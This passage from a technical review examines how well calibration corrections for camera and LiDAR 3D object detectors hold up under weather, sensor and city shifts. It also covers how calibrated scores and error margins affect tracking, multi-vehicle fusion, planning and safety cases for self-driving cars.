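Beemelmanns's group fitted each correction on clean data and then tested it under simulated corruption. The table gives D-ECE in percent, first on clean data and then averaged over all corruptions and severities.

| Correction | PETR (camera) | SECOND (LiDAR) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 → 13.0 | 15.5 → 22.5 |
| Isotonic, global | 7.5 → 12.0 | 9.9 → 15.7 |
| Platt, class-wise | 4.0 → 8.0 | 2.3 → 7.0 |
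| Isotonic, class-wise | 3.0 → 7.4 | 1.9 → 7.1 |
| Isotonic with density, global | 7.2 → 10.8 | 5.2 → 10.0 |
| Platt with density, class-wise | 3.9 → 7.8 | 2.2 → 6.8 |
| Isotonic with density, class-wise | 3.0 → 7.2 | 1.8 → 6.9 |

Class-wise isotonic regression reduced the camera detector's error by 5.6 percentage points both on clean data and under corruption. For the LiDAR detector, class-wise Platt scaling reduced error by 13.2 points on clean data and 15.5 under corruption. In absolute terms, the corrections helped at least as much under corruption as on clean data, but they left most of the error that the corruption added.

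With class-wise Platt scaling or isotonic regression, both detectors were better calibrated on corrupted data than they had been on clean data without correction, so "collapse" is too strong a word for what happened under corruption. Only the camera detector's global corrections left calibration under corruption close to the uncorrected level, although Beemelmanns and colleagues write this of the corrected detectors in general. Those global corrections had achieved little on clean data either. Fitting a separate correction for each class mattered far more than adding density.

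The correction of the error margins held up less well. Class-wise variance scaling lowered the camera detector's MCA for the centre by 2.7 points on clean data but by only 1.3 under corruption (from 5.1% to 3.8%). For the LiDAR detector, it lowered MCA by 3.2 points on clean data and 1.1 under corruption (from 6.4% to 5.3%).

The direction of the original errors probably explains the difference. Beemelmanns's group found that the uncorrected scores were overconfident. The corrections therefore mostly lowered them, and corruption then lowered precision further. The uncorrected margins were too narrow in some cases and too wide in others. Scaling narrowed the wide ones, which were then too narrow for the larger errors under corruption.

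### Where density helps and where it hurts

Density lowered the average D-ECE of every correction under corruption, but for class-wise isotonic regression the gain was only 0.2 points in both detectors and was uneven across corruptions. All figures are D-ECE in percent for class-wise isotonic regression.

| Corruption | PETR | PETR, with density | SECOND | SECOND, with density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
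| Snow | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Fog | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Motion blur | 6.3 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Excess brightness | 9.1 | 8.7 | – | – |
| Darkness | 8.4 | 6.5 | – | – |
| Fewer LiDAR beams | – | – | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Missing points | – | – | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Misaligned LiDAR | – | – | 11.0 | 9.3 |

The camera detector's average gain from adding density comes entirely from darkness. Over the other four corruptions, isotonic regression averaged 7.2% without density and 7.4% with it. The pattern is even clearer with Platt scaling, where density improved the camera detector's scores in darkness but made them slightly worse under every other corruption. For the LiDAR detector, density made isotonic regression worse in both kinds of bad weather. A benchmark with a different mix of corruptions could easily have reversed the average result.

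Density was more useful for the LiDAR detector's error margins. This table gives the MCA for the centre in percent, with class-wise corrections.

| Corruption | Untreated | Scaled | Scaled with density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5.9 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Fog | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Motion blur | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Fewer beams | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Missing points | 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Misaligned LiDAR | 8.2 | 7.6 | 8.9 |

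The adjustment works best in simulated snow, but it may have been near its limit there for most objects, which would leave it little room to respond to a heavier storm. If the margins are too narrow, an MCA of 4.5% means that the errors are about 15% larger than stated. The gain limit for this detector allows low density to widen the standard deviations by at most 7%. At that limit, the errors would be about 7% larger than stated and the MCA would be 2.3%, almost exactly the measured value.

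With a misaligned LiDAR, the density correction made the margins worse than no correction. The result with fewer beams is also doubtful, because the correction lowered the MCA but worsened the joint test of the three centre coordinates from 13.2 to 15.7 (0 is ideal). For the camera detector, it lowered the average MCA only from 3.8% to 3.5%.

### From Boston to Singapore

The test between cities uses only real data. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained PETR and calibrated it with class-wise corrections on scenes from Boston, then tested it on scenes from Singapore.

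| Measure | Untreated | Best correction without density | Same correction with density |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-ECE | 10.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| LaECE | 26.7 | 24.7 | 21.8 |
| MCA, centre | 10.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| MCA, size | 11.8 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| MCA, heading | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.2 |

The correction fitted in Boston halved the D-ECE in Singapore, and accounting for density removed almost a third of the remaining error. This is the strongest result for density-aware scores with class-wise corrections, but it comes from a single experiment with one detector, one pair of cities and the same sensors in both.

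The position margins improved much less. If they were too narrow, an MCA of 8.4% means the errors were still about 30% larger than stated. A tracker would then give the detector's measurements too much weight, even though the detector's confidence scores had become quite reliable.

### From KITTI to nuScenes

Feng's group tested a much larger shift, from KITTI to nuScenes, which differ in location, weather and LiDAR. The table gives the mean calibration error of their PIXOR detector, trained on KITTI cars.

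| Correction | Fitted on | Error on KITTI | Error on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.159 | 0.218 |
| Temperature scaling | KITTI | 0.059 | 0.126 |
| Isotonic regression | KITTI | 0.011 | 0.120 |
| Temperature scaling | 1% of nuScenes | – | 0.078 |
| Isotonic regression | 1% of nuScenes | – | 0.030 |

The corrections fitted on KITTI removed over 40% of the calibration error on nuScenes, which is why Feng and colleagues say that they generalise. But the error left after isotonic regression was 0.12 on nuScenes, which is eleven times as large as on KITTI and only a little lower than the uncorrected detector's error on KITTI.

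Isotonic regression also lost nearly all of its advantage over temperature scaling when the dataset changed, and regained it with a few labels from nuScenes. Constant offsets may be part of the reason. The average labelled car is 3.9 metres long in KITTI and 4.6 metres in nuScenes, according to Soum-Fontez and colleagues, so a detector trained on KITTI probably predicts boxes that are too short for nuScenes. Isotonic regression can correct this bias when fitted on nuScenes data, but not when fitted on KITTI data, which don't contain it. Temperature scaling can't correct it with either dataset, because it changes only the width of the margins.

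Correcting a detector's scores can make them match how often its reported boxes are correct, but it does not recover the objects the detector missed. A well-calibrated detector can therefore still be unusable after a shift. In tests by Soum-Fontez's group, the LiDAR detector CenterPoint had a mean average precision of 18.4 on nuScenes when trained there and 1.6 when trained on KITTI.

### How far a few labels go

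The 1% result is the best argument for collecting new data. If the sample is 1% of nuScenes's 40,000 labelled frames, it has 400 frames. Soum-Fontez's group counted an average of 11 cars per scan, so the sample would contain about 4,400 cars. Labelling them would be a small job compared with building a training set.

However, the result may overstate how well the method works. If the 400 frames were sampled at random from the same drives as the test frames, many would show the same parked cars as the test frames, a few seconds apart. Labels from one street may help less in another district.

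Rare classes need a larger sample. Estimating a precision of 0.8 to within 0.05 takes about 250 independent boxes near that score. nuScenes averages 11 cars but only 0.3 cyclists per scan, so a sample contains about 37 times as many cars as cyclists. Feng's experiment avoided this problem because it covered only cars. With few labels, engineers could keep each class's old Platt scaling and refit only the intercept, which is a single number. This would be enough if the shift mainly changed how common the objects are.

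### When the calibration data come from elsewhere

The clearest failure of a transferred correction is in 2D images, where, as described earlier, isotonic regression fitted on Objects365 raised a COCO detector's D-ECE. The detector ran on familiar data, and only the calibration data came from another dataset. Suppose that boxes with a score of 0.8 have a precision of 0.6 on Objects365 and 0.75 on COCO. A correction fitted on Objects365 would lower the score to 0.6, increasing the calibration error on COCO from 0.05 to 0.15.

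The score threshold has the same weakness, because engineers also choose it on calibration data. When Kuzucu's group chose thresholds on Objects365, the detector's localisation-recall-precision error on COCO rose from 57.3% to 61.5%. Choosing them on BDD100K raised the error on Cityscapes from 57.2% to 60.3%. After a shift, a car may therefore drop real objects or keep too many false ones, even if it uses the scores only to apply the threshold.

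In the training-loss study by Munir and colleagues, temperature scaling raised the D-ECE of the one-stage detector FCOS in all seven tests, for example from 18.4% to 22.7% in simulated fog. It lowered the D-ECE of the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN in all five. According to Kuzucu's group, studies of this kind fitted the temperature on a different dataset. Such a temperature helps only if the detector errs in the same direction on both datasets.

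Kuzucu's group also tested how well corrections fitted on the right dataset worked under later shifts. The table gives LaECE₀, the gap between score and overlap, as a percentage for Deformable DETR. Obj45K is a set of photographs based on Objects365. The fog in the last column is simulated.

| Method | COCO | COCO, corrupted | Obj45K | Cityscapes | Cityscapes, corrupted | Cityscapes, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
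| Untreated | 12.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 20.3 | 21.4 | 18.5 |
| Platt scaling | 9.6 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 7.7 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 10.0 |
| TCD | 13.0 | 14.6 | 16.3 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 24.4 |
| Cal-DETR | 11.6 | 13.8 | 18.8 | 21.3 | 23.0 | 20.0 |

The corrections kept most of their benefit in simulated fog and some of it under other corruptions. On Obj45K, calibration was slightly worse with the corrections than without them. Kuzucu and colleagues call this an expected drawback when the shift is large.

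The loss of accuracy after a shift is a poor guide to whether a correction still works. The uncorrected detector's localisation-recall-precision error was almost the same on corrupted COCO (71.5%) and Obj45K (72.0%), yet the correction worked on corrupted COCO and failed on Obj45K. Corrupted COCO keeps the original objects and labels. Obj45K has different scenes and annotators, which can change both how often a box is correct and what counts as correct.

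The two training-time methods, TCD and Cal-DETR, have the same problem, as both had higher error in fog than the untreated detector. TCD had lowered error in fog in its developers' tests, but those tests used different detectors, a different metric (D-ECE) and shorter training.

### Recalibrating without labels

Unlabelled recordings of a new place are much cheaper for a fleet to collect than labelled ones. Running the detector on them shows what scores it gives there, but not how often it is right. *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* (2024) addresses this problem for image classifiers by estimating their accuracy on the new data and fitting the correction to that estimate.

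*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how to spread such an estimate over the confidence bins. It rescales the accuracy of each bin m on the old data by the overall change in accuracy:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{new},m}=A_{\text{old},m}\times\frac{\hat{A}_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{old}}}$$

If overall accuracy falls from 0.90 to an estimated 0.72, the ratio is 0.8. A bin with an accuracy of 0.95 before the shift then gets an estimate of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If the classifier's average confidence in that bin is 0.93 on the new data, the correction should lower it by 0.17.

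The rule assumes that accuracy falls by the same proportion in every bin. The 2026 work reports that this roughly held in its tests, but it may not hold for detectors, because high precisions fall by a much smaller proportion than moderate ones when real objects become rarer, as shown earlier. Applying the same ratio to every bin would therefore lower high scores too much and low scores too little. Rescaling the ratio of correct to false boxes would suit that kind of shift better.

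### Self-training and wrong confidence

Self-training uses unlabelled data to change the detector itself. The detector trains on pseudo-labels, which are its own predicted boxes with confidence scores above a threshold.

Self-training depends on the detector's calibration under shift, where it is least reliable. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors under domain shift, points out that overconfident mistakes become pseudo-labels, while correct boxes with too little confidence are discarded. The next round of training reinforces both errors.

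Suppose that 1,000 boxes pass the threshold in fog and all receive the pseudo-label "object", but only 600 are correct. If the network cannot distinguish the 400 false boxes from the others, its training loss is lowest when it gives all 1,000 a score of 1. Its confidence rises to 1 while its precision stays at 0.6. In the next round, similar false boxes that were just below the threshold rise above it.

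Soft labels would limit the damage to calibration. If 60% of the pseudo-labels are correct, training with a target of 0.6 instead of 1 makes the loss lowest at a score of 0.6, which is calibrated. But choosing that target requires knowing the pseudo-labels' precision in fog. Many systems instead take the pseudo-labels from a "teacher", a slowly updated average of the network's recent versions. The survey concludes that this slows the feedback loop but doesn't stop it.

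Munir's group measured the calibration of adapted 2D detectors. EPM and SSAL build on FCOS, and SWDA builds on Faster R-CNN. SSAL uses self-training here, while the other two train the network to produce similar features for images from the original and new domains. "Game to street" means adapting from video game images to Cityscapes.

| Detector | Game to street, D-ECE | Game to street, AP | Clear to fog, D-ECE | Clear to fog, AP |
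|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, not adapted | 12.2 | 37.6 | 18.4 | 20.4 |
| EPM | 16.0 | 46.7 | 15.7 | 38.6 |
| SSAL | 13.6 | 49.5 | 22.1 | 35.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, not adapted | 13.9 | 33.9 | 8.4 | 22.7 |
| SWDA | 14.6 | 40.9 | 11.2 | 36.6 |

Adaptation raised average precision by 7 to 18 points in all six comparisons but worsened calibration, measured by D-ECE, in five of them. Part of the increase in D-ECE may be harmless, because an adapted detector finds difficult objects that the original one missed, and D-ECE does not count missed objects. Adding the TCD loss during adaptation lowered D-ECE in all six cases, most of all for EPM on street images (from 16.0% to 9.9%), so part of the increase is avoidable.

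### Adapting a 3D detector while it drives

Test-time adaptation updates the network during use, using only the incoming scans. Li, Hu and Duan (2026) compared several such methods in *FIND*, on a version of the SECOND detector. Their own method runs two copies of the detector. The first receives only the points that carry the more stable parts of an object's shape. Its predicted boxes serve as pseudo-labels to train the second, which receives distorted points.

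FIND improves accuracy far more than any correction of the scores could. On KITTI cars, it raised the average precision of a detector trained on nuScenes from 13.8 without adaptation to 54.7, and that of one trained on Waymo from 26.7 to 67.1. A detector trained on KITTI's labels reached 73.5.

However, adaptation does not always help. When Li and colleagues tested the Waymo detector on a corrupted version of KITTI, an older adaptation method, Tent, lowered its average precision from 10.2 to 7.4 under motion blur. Under a simulated change of sensor, Tent and another method, CoTTA, both did slightly worse than no adaptation.

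These comparisons measure accuracy, so the effect on calibration has to be inferred. Tent adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its predictions, which can make them overconfident. For example, boxes with a score of 0.7 and a precision of 0.7 are calibrated. Raising their score to 0.95 lowers the entropy from 0.61 to 0.20 nats, but if precision stays at 0.7, the score is now 0.25 too high. Methods based on pseudo-labels risk the feedback loop described above.

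Test-time adaptation also makes any correction fitted beforehand less reliable. Temperature, Platt and isotonic corrections are fitted to the errors of one particular network, and adaptation keeps changing that network. A density model fitted to the network's features has the same problem. Engineers cannot refit the corrections or the density model on the road without labels.

Speed is a further obstacle. On a consumer graphics card, Tent took 88 milliseconds per scan, FIND took 194 and a method called MOS took about three seconds. The LiDAR in nuScenes delivers a scan every 50 milliseconds. A car could adapt on a fraction of its scans, but it would react more slowly.

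### Simulated and real weather

Simulated corruption changes only the sensor data, whereas real snow also changes the traffic and its surroundings. Fewer people cycle, drivers keep longer gaps, and snowbanks line the road. Having fewer cyclists lowers precision even if the sensor works perfectly, but MultiCorrupt cannot reproduce this effect because each corrupted scene contains the same cyclists as the clean one.

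The benchmark may therefore make fixed corrections look more durable than they are. The 2D results also suggest this, since corrections still worked on COCO images with simulated corruption but failed on new photographs that were about equally hard for the detector. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* similarly reports that the gains adaptation methods make in moving from synthetic to real images often do not carry over to moves between two real datasets, which also differ in their mix of objects and scene layout.

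Fixed corrections reduced the error under the real shifts that Feng et al. and Beemelmanns et al. tested, which is a more favourable result than the one on Obj45K. But neither test isolates the effect of weather or of a new sensor.

Studies of real bad weather cover accuracy better than calibration. *WILD SAM* (2026) tests adapted LiDAR detectors in real rain and snow from the MSU-4S dataset, and filters their pseudo-labels because those from bad-weather scans are especially noisy. In 2D, on the real fog photographs that Taylor's group used, some boxes with low calibrated probabilities were correct nearly twice as often as those probabilities implied, so scores in real fog can be too low as well as too high. A correction that always lowers confidence in unfamiliar weather would have made those underestimates worse.

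Richter's group drove with a 64-line and a 32-line LiDAR on the same roof. Recordings like these would allow a cleaner test of whether a correction still works on a new sensor, because it could be fitted on one sensor's scans and tested on the other's with the same streets, traffic and weather.

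## Whether better calibration improves tracking, planning and safety

A calibration correction that still works in snow matters for driving only if it changes what the car does. Better calibration may help because later stages of the car's software combine the detector's output with other evidence, and they can weigh that output properly only if its scores and error margins are right. However, many calibration errors may be harmless. If a car brakes for anything with a score above 0.5, lowering a score from 0.95 to 0.85 may improve D-ECE but won't change whether the car brakes.

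### One step of a Kalman filter

Suppose a tracker predicts that a car is 20 metres ahead, the detector places it at 21 metres, and both errors have a true standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The Kalman filter gives the measurement a weight of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5, so the estimate moves 0.5 metres. If the detector instead reports a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the weight becomes 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), and the estimate moves 0.96 metres. The table shows how far the estimate moves for several reported standard deviations, all in metres.

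| Detector reports | Estimate moves | Filter reports for the estimate | True deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Small calibration errors hardly affect the filter's position estimate. If the detector gives an error margin of 0.4 metres when the correct margin is 0.5, the estimate is about 2% less accurate. A margin of 0.1 metres makes it 36% less accurate, and the filter's own error margin is then almost five times too small. A detector margin that is five times too large reduces accuracy by the same amount, but the filter's own margin is then about right.

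The tracking filter weights its prediction and the detection using only the ratio of their variances. If both have a stated deviation of 0.1 metres but a true deviation of 0.5 metres, the filter correctly moves its position estimate halfway to the detection, but it reports a deviation of 0.07 metres when the true one is 0.35. Tracking benchmarks score positions and identities, so they would not reveal this error.

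### Adding uncertainty and calibrating it

Trackers commonly use the same measurement variance for every detection. *Uncertainty-Aware Voxel based 3D Object Detection and Tracking with von-Mises Loss* (Zhong, Zhu and Peng, 2020) instead used variances predicted by a head added to the SECOND detector to track cars on KITTI. With a constant variance of 1, the average precision of the tracked boxes was 13.0. Setting the constants to the median of the network's predictions raised it to 29.4. Using the predicted variance for each box gave 29.1 with the default training settings.

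In that comparison, a better constant variance could explain the whole gain in average precision, without any information about which boxes were doubtful. Separate variances did reduce identity switches, where a track jumps from one object to another, from about 41,000 to 23,000, but the share of cars that the tracker mostly lost rose from 28% to 53%. Other training settings gave average precisions from 20.7 to 42.3, and the highest came from one of the less accurate detectors. Zhong and colleagues did not measure calibration or test under distribution shift, so their results show that tracking is sensitive to the variances but not that calibrated variances are best.

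Su and colleagues separated the effect of using a detector's predicted uncertainty from the effect of calibrating it. They tracked vehicles in simulated traffic with a fixed variance, then with the detector's predicted standard deviations, and then with the same deviations after conformal scaling. The table gives HOTA, a tracking score that combines detection, position and identity. One of the two detectors pools the LiDAR points of several vehicles, and the other, DiscoNet, combines their neural network features.

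| Tracker and detector | Fixed variance | Predicted deviations | Predicted and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT, pooled points | 41.34 | 41.67 | 41.80 |
| SORT, DiscoNet | 41.80 | 42.23 | 42.23 |
| ByteTrack, pooled points | 42.05 | 42.49 | 42.62 |
| ByteTrack, DiscoNet | 42.64 | 42.85 | 43.09 |

Using the predicted deviations added about 0.35 points on average, and calibrating them added another 0.13. Both gains are small.

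Calibration mattered more for matching detections to tracks. Su's group paired detections and tracks that SORT had left unmatched if the negative log-likelihood of the track's position, under the detection's predicted uncertainty, was below a fixed limit. With raw standard deviations and pooled points, this step left HOTA at 41.34. With scaled deviations, it raised HOTA to 41.73. The raw deviations were probably so small that almost every pair exceeded the limit. A filter that averages two positions can tolerate moderately wrong deviations, but with a fixed limit the same error can cause a lost track. The test data came from the same simulation as the calibration data, so the experiment does not cover distribution shift.

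### High tracking scores with wrong margins

On real driving data, the settings that give the best tracking can give the worst-calibrated error margins. In *CANMOT*, Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026) tracked the same CenterPoint detections on nuScenes with different variances for the detector's errors and for unpredicted motion. They scored tracking with AMOTA, which penalises missed objects, false tracks and identity switches. They checked the error margins with ANEES, the average squared error in units of the stated variance, summed over nine outputs, which is ideally 9.

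| Variances for each class | AMOTA | ANEES | Typical error relative to the stated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both measured on training data | 72.0 | 52.3 | 2.4 times |
| Detector's measured, motion's tuned for AMOTA | 73.5 | 20.4 | 1.5 times |
| Both tuned for AMOTA | 73.8 | 2,092 | 15 times |

The last 0.3 points of AMOTA came with margins ten times further from the true values. This can happen because the tracker matches boxes by their geometry, so, by the ratio argument, multiplying all its variances by the same number would leave the tracks almost unchanged. Tuning for AMOTA alone therefore does little to select the right scale.

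Even the best-calibrated version was overconfident, with about 25% of its errors exceeding a limit that only 5% should exceed. For the version with the highest AMOTA, the figure was 94%. Osterburg and colleagues tuned and tested on the same validation data, which favours the tuned versions, and they did not test under distribution shift. Even so, choosing a tracker by its benchmark score would produce margins that a planner could not use.

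### Tracking in simulated bad weather

The most direct test of calibration and tracking in bad weather uses fixed cameras that watch pedestrians, not car-mounted cameras. *CalibTrack* (Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian, 2026) gave three trackers identical detections and changed only the stated position uncertainty. It compared four ways to set that uncertainty: a hand-tuned rule based mainly on distance, the same rule divided by the confidence score, the rule multiplied by one fitted factor, and a small network that predicts the uncertainty of each detection.

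The table gives results for one of the trackers on WildTrack, a set of real recordings from seven cameras. IDF1 measures how well the tracker keeps each person's identity. The error ratio is the squared error relative to the stated variance, so 1 is ideal and values above 1 mean overconfidence. The last two columns average the results over six altered versions of the images, with changes that include generated weather, noise and discoloured lenses.

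| Uncertainty from | IDF1, clean | Error ratio, clean | IDF1, altered | Error ratio, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned rule | 95.5 | 0.45 | 75.8 | 0.86 |
| Rule divided by confidence | 84.4 | 1.47 | 75.4 | 2.73 |
| Rule with one fitted factor | 91.2 | 4.00 | 73.2 | 7.67 |
| Learned for each detection | 89.6 | 1.13 | 77.6 | 1.58 |

Better average calibration did not mean better tracking on either clean or altered images. On clean images, the learned uncertainty had the best error ratio, but the hand-tuned rule tracked better, with margins that were too wide. On altered images, the hand-tuned rule had the best error ratio, but the learned uncertainty tracked better. Roberts and colleagues also found, when they changed the network's training loss, that the version with better average calibration in bad conditions tracked worse.

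A post-hoc correction can make tracking worse, as the fitted factor did. The researchers computed the factor from a trimmed average to limit the influence of extreme errors. It reduced every variance to 11% of its original value, which made the margins much too narrow and lowered IDF1 in both conditions.

A single scaling factor also cannot suit both high-confidence and low-confidence detections. For the least confident fifth of detections, errors on altered images were about four times as large as the scaled margins implied. Fitting a separate factor for each condition reduced this mismatch but did not remove it. This supports predicting uncertainty for each object, even though the average error ratio was a poor guide to tracking performance.

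*Easy-Poly* (2025), a 3D tracker for driving, weights its Kalman updates by the detector's confidence and reports better tracking. But a score of 0.9 can be a perfectly calibrated probability that a pedestrian is there, whether the position is accurate to 10 centimetres or a metre. *UTrack* (2024) makes this objection for 2D tracking and instead estimates position uncertainty from the spread of the duplicate boxes that non-maximum suppression would delete.

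Learned uncertainty gave the best IDF1 with all three trackers on altered WildTrack images, but with only one on MultiviewX, a more crowded synthetic dataset. Roberts's group attributes the difference to the crowding, which hides more people and makes neighbours harder to tell apart.

The test of distribution shift was also limited. The researchers left one condition out of the network's training and tested on it, but the detector had always trained on that condition, so the test did not show what happens when the detector also faces new conditions, such as a car's first snowstorm. On the held-out condition, the learned uncertainty still beat the fitted factor on WildTrack, but the hand-tuned rule did better on two of three tracking measures.

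### Combining boxes from several vehicles

Calibration helps more clearly when software must choose between two detectors. *Model-Agnostic Multi-Agent Perception Framework* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates vehicles that share their LiDAR detections by radio. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box for each detected car, whichever vehicle it came from.

For example, one vehicle's detector may give a well-placed box a score of 0.6, although 90% of its boxes with that score are correct. Another vehicle's detector may give a poorly placed box a score of 0.8, although only half of its boxes with that score are correct. Calibration changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.5, so the well-placed box now ranks higher. Correcting a single detector's scores would not change which boxes rank highest.

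Xu's group corrected each detector with a curve that has two parameters:

$$s'=1-(1-s^a)^b$$

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, a score of 0.64 becomes 0.8. The first vehicle uses PointPillars as its detector. The table shows average precision when the other vehicles use either a differently trained copy of PointPillars or SECOND.

| Boxes used | PointPillars, other training | SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| First vehicle only | 0.602 | 0.602 |
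| All vehicles, uncorrected scores | 0.691 | 0.723 |
| All vehicles, calibrated scores | 0.734 | 0.776 |

The gains of 0.043 and 0.053 come from calibration alone, since every detector already had confidence scores. They are much larger than the gains from calibrating margins in Su's tracking tests, although the two evaluation scores are not comparable. Xu and colleagues propose that each manufacturer fit its correction on a shared public dataset such as nuScenes or Waymo. That would put the manufacturers' confidence scores on a common scale for that dataset, but a vehicle with another sensor or in another city could lose the benefit. Xu and colleagues did not test new weather or a new sensor.

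### Which errors change a planner's decision

The tracking and fusion experiments don't include a planner, so they don't show whether a car would have braked earlier or kept a wider gap. Simple decision rules indicate which calibration errors could matter.

Taylor and colleagues propose that a car react to a detected box if the probability p that the box is real is at least 1/(1 + λ), where a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm. Below that cut-off, the expected loss from a false alarm, 1 − p, exceeds the expected loss from a miss, λp. If λ = 10, the cut-off is about 0.09, and calibration errors change the decision only when they move a score across it.

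Boxes whose miscalibration does not affect driving can dominate the average calibration error. For example, a detector might output 990 car boxes with a score of 0.95 and a precision of 0.85, and 10 boxes for nearby pedestrians with a score of 0.05 and a precision of 0.3. The car boxes contribute 9.9 percentage points to D-ECE, but correcting their scores would not change the vehicle's behavior, because it reacts to them at either score. The pedestrian boxes contribute only 0.25 points, but at a score of 0.05 the vehicle ignores all ten, three of which are real people. Averaging over classes, as the nuScenes benchmark does, gives pedestrians more weight but still does not separate near objects from far ones.

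Error margins usually matter most on the side of a box that faces the self-driving car. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) evaluates detectors from this car's viewpoint, checking for boxes that leave the facing side of an obstacle uncovered or overestimate the distance to a nearby one. A planner might stop the car two standard deviations short of the estimated rear of a stationary car. If the true deviation is 0.5 metres and the detector reports it correctly, the buffer is 1 metre and is too short 2% of the time. If the detector reports 0.1 metres instead, the buffer is 0.2 metres and is too short 34% of the time. The same mistake for a car parked across the road might have no effect.

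Calibration can't correct for objects the detector never reports, because they have no score or margin to adjust, and these objects can account for most of the errors after a shift. Oksuz and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on nuImages, a set of camera images related to nuScenes, and tested it on BDD100K. At the thresholds they chose, the detector missed 58% of objects, while only 13% of the boxes it reported were false, according to figures cited by Taylor's group.

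Adding simulated corruption to the BDD100K images made that detector look better calibrated but worse at detection. Its LaECE fell from 9.5% to 7.2%, while its localisation-recall-precision error, which includes missed objects, rose from 73.1% to 83.0%. Calibration alone would therefore make the corrupted images seem safer. Part of the fall in LaECE may have occurred because the test let the detector reject the most heavily corrupted images.

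### Rejecting a whole scene

A car can also respond to uncertainty about the scene as a whole. Rosèn (2024), in *Uncertainty estimation in multi-modal 3D object detection*, lists slowing down, handing control to the driver and coming to a safe stop as possible precautions. Each needs a rule for when the detector's output is too unreliable to use.

The self-aware detection task by Oksuz's group requires a 2D camera detector to either report calibrated boxes for each image or reject the image and leave it to a human. The task penalises the detector for rejecting familiar or mildly corrupted images, and for accepting images that contain none of the objects it was trained to detect. The detector may either accept or reject the most severely corrupted images.

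The baseline measures an image's uncertainty by averaging 1 minus the score over the three most confident boxes, so scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give an uncertainty of 0.2. Its uncertainty limit comes from ordinary validation images with the labelled objects blanked out, which stand in for unfamiliar images.

This measure separated BDD100K street scenes from unrelated photographs with an AUC of 0.97 for Faster R-CNN. In a parallel test on everyday photographs, uncertainty rose with the severity of corruption, and average precision fell as uncertainty rose. Confidence scores worked better than predicted box variances in that test, with an AUC of 0.94 against 0.88. Scores that are poorly calibrated under shift can therefore still indicate that something is wrong with a scene.

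The test on everyday photographs is the clearest example of a large calibration gain that did not change decisions to accept or reject images. Correcting the scores reduced calibration error (LaECE) from 41.7% to 17.2%, but the balanced accuracy of those decisions stayed at 83.2% and the detection error at 74.8%. Choosing a better threshold for image uncertainty raised balanced accuracy to 87.7%.

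The measure has a serious gap for driving because it uses only the most confident boxes. If a detector finds three cars with scores of 0.95 and misses a pedestrian, the uncertainty is 0.05 and the car accepts the scene. The car could also wrongly reject an empty road, which contains no confident boxes and so resembles the blanked-out images used as unfamiliar examples. The unfamiliar test images were also easy to recognise. They included plants, animals and house numbers, whereas a car needs to recognise when it can no longer perceive a street well.

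False alarms would also limit such a rule. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images rejects one in 20, or an average of one per second for a camera recording 20 images per second. The car would have to combine evidence from many images before acting, and at 100 km/h it travels 28 metres every second it waits. Slowing down early is probably a better response to a doubtful signal than an immediate handover, because a false alarm then delays the car only slightly.

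### Evidence for a safety case

Rosèn suggests that uncertainty estimates could also help validate a car against safety standards. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any part failing, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 covers the safety case for an autonomous vehicle, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

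Average calibration error would be weak evidence in a safety argument, because it can improve while a detector misses more objects. Better evidence would be how many pedestrians within braking distance the detector misses at the threshold the car uses, and how often the near side of an obstacle lies outside its stated margin. Both figures would need to be measured separately for each kind of weather, light and sensor. Engineers should also check the margins after the tracker, since the tracking results indicate that tuning it can make them wrong even if the detector's own margins were right.
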